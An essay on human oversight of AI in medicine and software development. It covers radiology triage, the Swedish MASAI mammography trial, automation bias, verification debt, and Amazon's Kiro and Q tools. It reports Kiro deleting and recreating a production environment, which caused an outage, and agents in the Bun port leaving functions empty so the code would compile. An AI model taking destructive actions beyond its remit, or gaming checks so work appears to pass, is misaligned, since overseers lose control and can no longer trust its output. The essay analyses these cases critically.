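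Reading scans faster is only useful if it helps patients, and there is less evidence that it does. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that the average stay of patients with brain bleeds at one hospital fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days after it adopted a triage tool. This only compared stays before and after the change, so other changes in care could account for the drop. None of the studies in the table measured the effect of the boldest part of Vogels's design, texting the neurologist before a radiologist had seen the scan.

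### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger. In his Amsterdam talk, Vogels cited an unnamed Swedish study in which AI matched two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) have since published the full results of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial enrolled 53,043 women in the group screened with AI and 52,872 in the group screened without it between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

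Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the AI group, software sent each one to either one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, brings together the results from the trial's papers:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
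| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The last row shows 12% fewer later diagnoses with AI. Chance could explain this gap, because the trial's margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported it as a reduction due to AI. The trial showed that AI support was no worse on this measure and found more cancers at screening without more false alarms. It didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

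MASAI is good evidence for combining AI with radiologists, though the software did more than advise them. It decided which women got a second reader, whereas under the old rule all of them did. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports letting software allocate experts' attention, but it can't show whether that one radiologist is necessary, because no group's mammograms were read by AI alone.

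### Whether the person improves the result

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. It is the most obvious threat to Vogels's principle, because a person who agrees with everything is only formally making the decision. Sánchez cites an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. He treats these findings as signals from small or limited studies, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

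The radiologists in Seoul did better. The software missed two bleeds and raised four false alarms, but the radiologists got all six cases right. They were experienced, already very accurate without help, and could look at each patient's history. This supports the argument that people catch mistakes by using context the model lacks, although six cases is a small test.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skill people need to review its predictions. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they started using AI routinely. Sánchez's review reports both results. The second study compared two periods without a control group, so the fall may have had other causes. A hospital could check for a similar decline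 by having its doctors do some procedures without AI.

To improve a model's results, a human reviewer has to correct more errors than he or she introduces. Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 cases right. A reviewer who fixes four of its eight mistakes but overturns five correct answers lowers the total to 91. Something like this may have happened in a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

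That was one trial on written cases, where nobody had to examine a patient or notice what the notes left out. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are much stronger, so the model's lead on such cases would probably be larger today. Savage's radiologists, however, did better than their tool. Always giving the person the last word will therefore lower accuracy in some tasks and raise it in others. Testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases would show which happens in a given task.

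### When a person should have the last word

Accountability is a better general argument than accuracy for leaving decisions to people. A patient can ask a named doctor for an explanation or complain to a regulator, while responsibility for a model is spread among its developer, the hospital and the user. The argument is weaker if the doctor has ten seconds per case and no realistic chance to disagree, because the hospital then has someone to blame but patients are no safer.

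Rare errors are another reason to involve people, but checking only the alarms won't reveal them. In the earlier example with 20 bleeds, the system raises no alarm on 933 scans, two of which show bleeds. An auditor picking from those scans at random would need to read about 470, on average, for each missed bleed. This is tedious, but without such checks a model can get worse without anyone noticing. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

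The strongest practical objection to leaving decisions to people is speed. In an emergency-department study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the AI result was ready after an average of 12 minutes and the radiologist's after 71. Waiting for the radiologist before taking any action would add about an hour's delay. Payments leave even less time. Caylent reports that a Pix transfer in Brazil takes ten seconds, so a bank can't have a person approve every payment first. It can, however, hold suspicious payments automatically and have a person examine them afterwards.

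Some medical software already works without a specialist's review. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system checked for eye damage, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The task suits automation because the question is narrow and researchers can measure the error rate. Letting software act first also makes sense for the neurologist's text message, since a false alarm means losing some sleep. It would be much harder to justify for surgery, because nobody can undo an operation.

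In *Werner Vogels' Tech Predictions for 2026 and Beyond*, Vogels later described a new era of "AI in the human loop, not the other way around". The usual phrase, "human in the loop", means that a person checks a machine's work. Vogels's version puts the person's work first and gives the machine a part in it. A team still has to work out which actions need approval. His first prediction on the same page was that companion robots would help with loneliness, and no professional can approve everything a robot does in someone's home. The people responsible for such a robot have to decide beforehand what it may do and when it must call someone.

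## Writing software with Amazon Q, CodeWhisperer and their successors

The last part of the keynote applied Vogels's principle to the jobs of his listeners, most of whom worked with software. AWS had two AI products for them. CodeWhisperer, launched in 2022, suggested code in the editor as a developer typed. Amazon Q, which Adam Selipsky had announced two days earlier, was a chat assistant that answered questions about AWS and about a customer's own data. It could also upgrade old Java programs to a newer version of the language. According to ITPro, Selipsky said AWS developers had completed 1,000 of these upgrades in two days.

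Vogels described a routine for working with such tools in which the developer asks for something, adjusts the result, and repeats until it is right. For example, a developer might ask for a function that calculates delivery charges, notice that it ignores the shop's free-delivery offer, ask again with the offer included, and test the new version before keeping it. The developer makes every decision, which is realistic as long as each piece of code is short enough to read.

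The Java upgrades already made this routine hard to keep up. At an hour per check, one person would need about half a year to check 1,000 upgrades. So either many developers shared the work or the checks were quick.

In predictions published that morning, Vogels expected assistants to grow from code generators into teachers and collaborators. They quickly became collaborators, and some now do whole jobs alone. Whether they became good teachers is less clear. Two years later, Vogels said that "the craft is still learned person to person".

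### From assistants to agents

A coding assistant suggests code for a developer to accept, while a coding agent carries out a task itself by changing files and running commands. In April 2024, AWS folded CodeWhisperer into Amazon Q Developer, the version of Q for programmers. AWS still maintained Q Developer's plug-ins for four code editors in June 2026, when *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) announced fixes for two security flaws. By then AWS also had Kiro, a newer product that relies on agents.

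In Vogels's 2025 keynote, transcribed in *Think in Context*, guest speaker Clare Liguori, a senior engineer on the Kiro team, explained how Kiro began. She had been "vibe coding", describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. The code was good, but the software didn't do what she wanted. Her prompts grew longer until they were specifications, so her team decided to build a tool around specifications.

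They first tried writing specifications as tests, but tests couldn't capture everything developers wanted. A single specification for the whole system became too long to use. They settled on three documents for each new feature: requirements, a design and a list of tasks. The developer can correct all three before the agent writes any code.

Liguori's example was a feature that tells users when an agent needs their attention. The team expected a small change, but Kiro produced a design for an entire notification system inside the agent's code. The engineers saw the problem at the design stage and moved most of the work elsewhere. Liguori said they finished in roughly half the time that vibe coding would have taken. That figure is a guess because nobody built the feature both ways, but rejecting a design clearly wastes less work than rejecting a finished program.

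Kiro now gives the tasks to several agents at once, according to Kiro's *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*. In August 2026 AWS released Kiro Crew, a free workspace for running many agents. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reports that work such as investigating outages and sorting support tickets can continue there "without active supervision".

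### Verification debt and the 2025 keynote

In his last re:Invent keynote, in December 2025, Vogels told developers that they would write less code and review more. People come to understand a program as they write it, so when a machine writes it, they have to build that understanding afterwards. Vogels called the resulting gap "verification debt" and warned that software could move towards production before anyone had validated what it does.

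Verification debt grows whenever code arrives faster than people can read it. If an agent produces 3,000 lines a day and a developer can read 1,000 of them carefully, 40,000 lines will be unread after 20 working days. AWS could plan to fix the shortcut it took with Lambda because it knew about it, but nobody knows which of the unread lines are wrong.

Vogels's answer was to rely on "mechanisms" instead of good intentions. He told a story about Jeff Bezos sitting beside a customer-service agent who correctly predicted that a caller would return a table. About 70% of those tables were being returned because of bad packaging. Everybody wanted to solve the problem, but nothing changed until Amazon gave its agents a button that took a product off sale.

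Vogels saw code review as the same kind of mechanism and called it the "control point" where people bring their judgement back in. For changes that might lose customers' data, AWS's S3 storage team also requires an engineer to write down the change, every threat to the data and the safeguards against each one. Vogels also asked senior and junior engineers to review more code together. His rule for responsibility was "You build it, you own it", so a company that breaks a regulation can't blame the AI.

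This was a sensible revision. In 2023 the developer approved each suggestion, while in 2025 Vogels placed the main human decisions in the specification before coding and the review afterward. But reviewers can only control what they have time to read, and verification debt exists because they are falling behind. Vogels also mentioned automated tests and mathematical checks, which have since become much more important.

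### Failures involving Amazon's own tools

Later that month AWS had an outage involving Kiro. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem.

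The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the permissions allowed a deletion and the agent carried it out. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the running system, but would probably have hesitated first. Amazon then required peer review for access to production systems (the ones customers use), which is close to the control point Vogels had just recommended.

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the phrase had disappeared before the meeting about the outages. Fortune (2026) described a reported plan to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

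Amazon denied introducing any new approval rule. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's version is a difficult case for Vogels's principle, because the software only advised and a professional decided. The engineer may have trusted the tool too much or lacked an easy way to tell that the advice was out of date. Showing the source and its date next to each recommendation would make outdated advice easier to spot.

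A security failure in July 2025 also began with excessive permissions. An attacker used an access credential to add malicious code to the Amazon Q Developer extension, and AWS's automated process included it in a release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the code reached users but failed to run because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS replaced the credential and released a clean version. This case and the Kiro outage suggest that companies should limit what a tool can do before they worry about how well it reasons.

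### Whether a person can still decide

A team at AWS has shown that the 2023 arrangement can still work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Less than 14 minutes later, an agent had written a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. About 97% of the agent's actions only read data, so the team can require approval for the rest without slowing the agent down much.

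In November 2026, another AWS team released AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, writes that agents produced all the code and that his team had not reviewed any of it. Less than a year earlier, Vogels had called reviews "crucial".

Goldberg's original experiment used Kiro in three steps:

1. Write tests based on AWS's command-line tool.
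2. Correct the tests until they pass against the real AWS.
3. Build an imitation that passes the same tests.

Kiro produced a passable copy of one service in 15 minutes and attempted the rest over a weekend, though turning the result into a product took longer. The method works because every test can be checked against the real AWS. Errors in an emulator are also fairly harmless, since they usually mean that a program works on a laptop and then fails in the cloud.

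Porting Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, was harder. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days while he supervised. He has a reason to present the result favorably, since Anthropic owns Bun and made the model he used, but he also describes in detail what went wrong.

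The final change added just over a million lines. Someone reading 200 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about two and a half working years to get through them. Sumner relied on other checks:

- **A trial run.** He spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
- **AI reviewers.** At least two checked each change. They saw the new code without its author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong. One found code that released a piece of memory while another part of the program still needed it.
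- **The compiler.** Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many memory errors. The agents had about 16,000 compiler errors of all kinds to fix.
- **The old tests.** Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. They made more than a million individual checks on each main platform.

Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original. When agents got code to compile by leaving functions empty, he changed the reviewers' instructions instead of repairing each function by hand. He decided when the new version was ready to merge.

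The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also did necessary work. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left it out of the released program, so a feature worked in the developers' test version and broke for users. Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent left in place. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the new limit. A test suite can easily miss a fault like this if none of its projects is large enough.

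In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of new code. Andrew Kelley leads the Zig project, so he isn't neutral, and "unreviewed" is too strong because AI reviewers checked every line and Sumner read part of the code. But he is right that passing the old tests only shows that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases those tests cover. The Rust compiler catches some of the bugs that the tests miss, though the port turns off some of its memory protections in roughly 4% of the code. Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so it may have missed the same problems both times.

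Few companies could copy this safely. Gergely Orosz writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it takes an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A new product also has no old version to compare it with, so its developers have to decide what correct behaviour is.

The port also changes the earlier calculation about rewriting programs in Rust. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thought three engineers would otherwise have needed a year. At that price, a rewrite that saved $8,000 a month would pay for itself in about 21 months, compared with more than three years for the $300,000 rewrite in the earlier example. But Bun became only 2% to 5% faster, so the main benefit was fewer memory errors.

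AWS is now trying to find the faults that tests miss. At re:Invent in November 2026 it announced Project Code Confidence, which combines language models with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A proof can cover every possible sequence of events at once, whereas a test covers only one, and a large system has far too many to test individually. AWS compared them to the possible orders of a pack of cards, of which there are about 8 × 10⁶⁷.

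The system reads the code and its documentation to work out what the program should do, then tries to prove that the program always does it. If the proof fails, the system writes a test to confirm the bug and suggests a fix for a developer to make. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, reports that AWS tried the system on 22 open-source projects. One bug it found, in a database used for payments, could have charged customers twice.

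Proving that code matches its documentation doesn't prove that the documentation is right. If the documentation specifies a delivery charge on every order, but the shop's owner meant to exempt large ones, code that matches it can still overcharge people. A developer who can't read 49,000 lines in a day can still read a page of requirements and ask the owner whether it is right.
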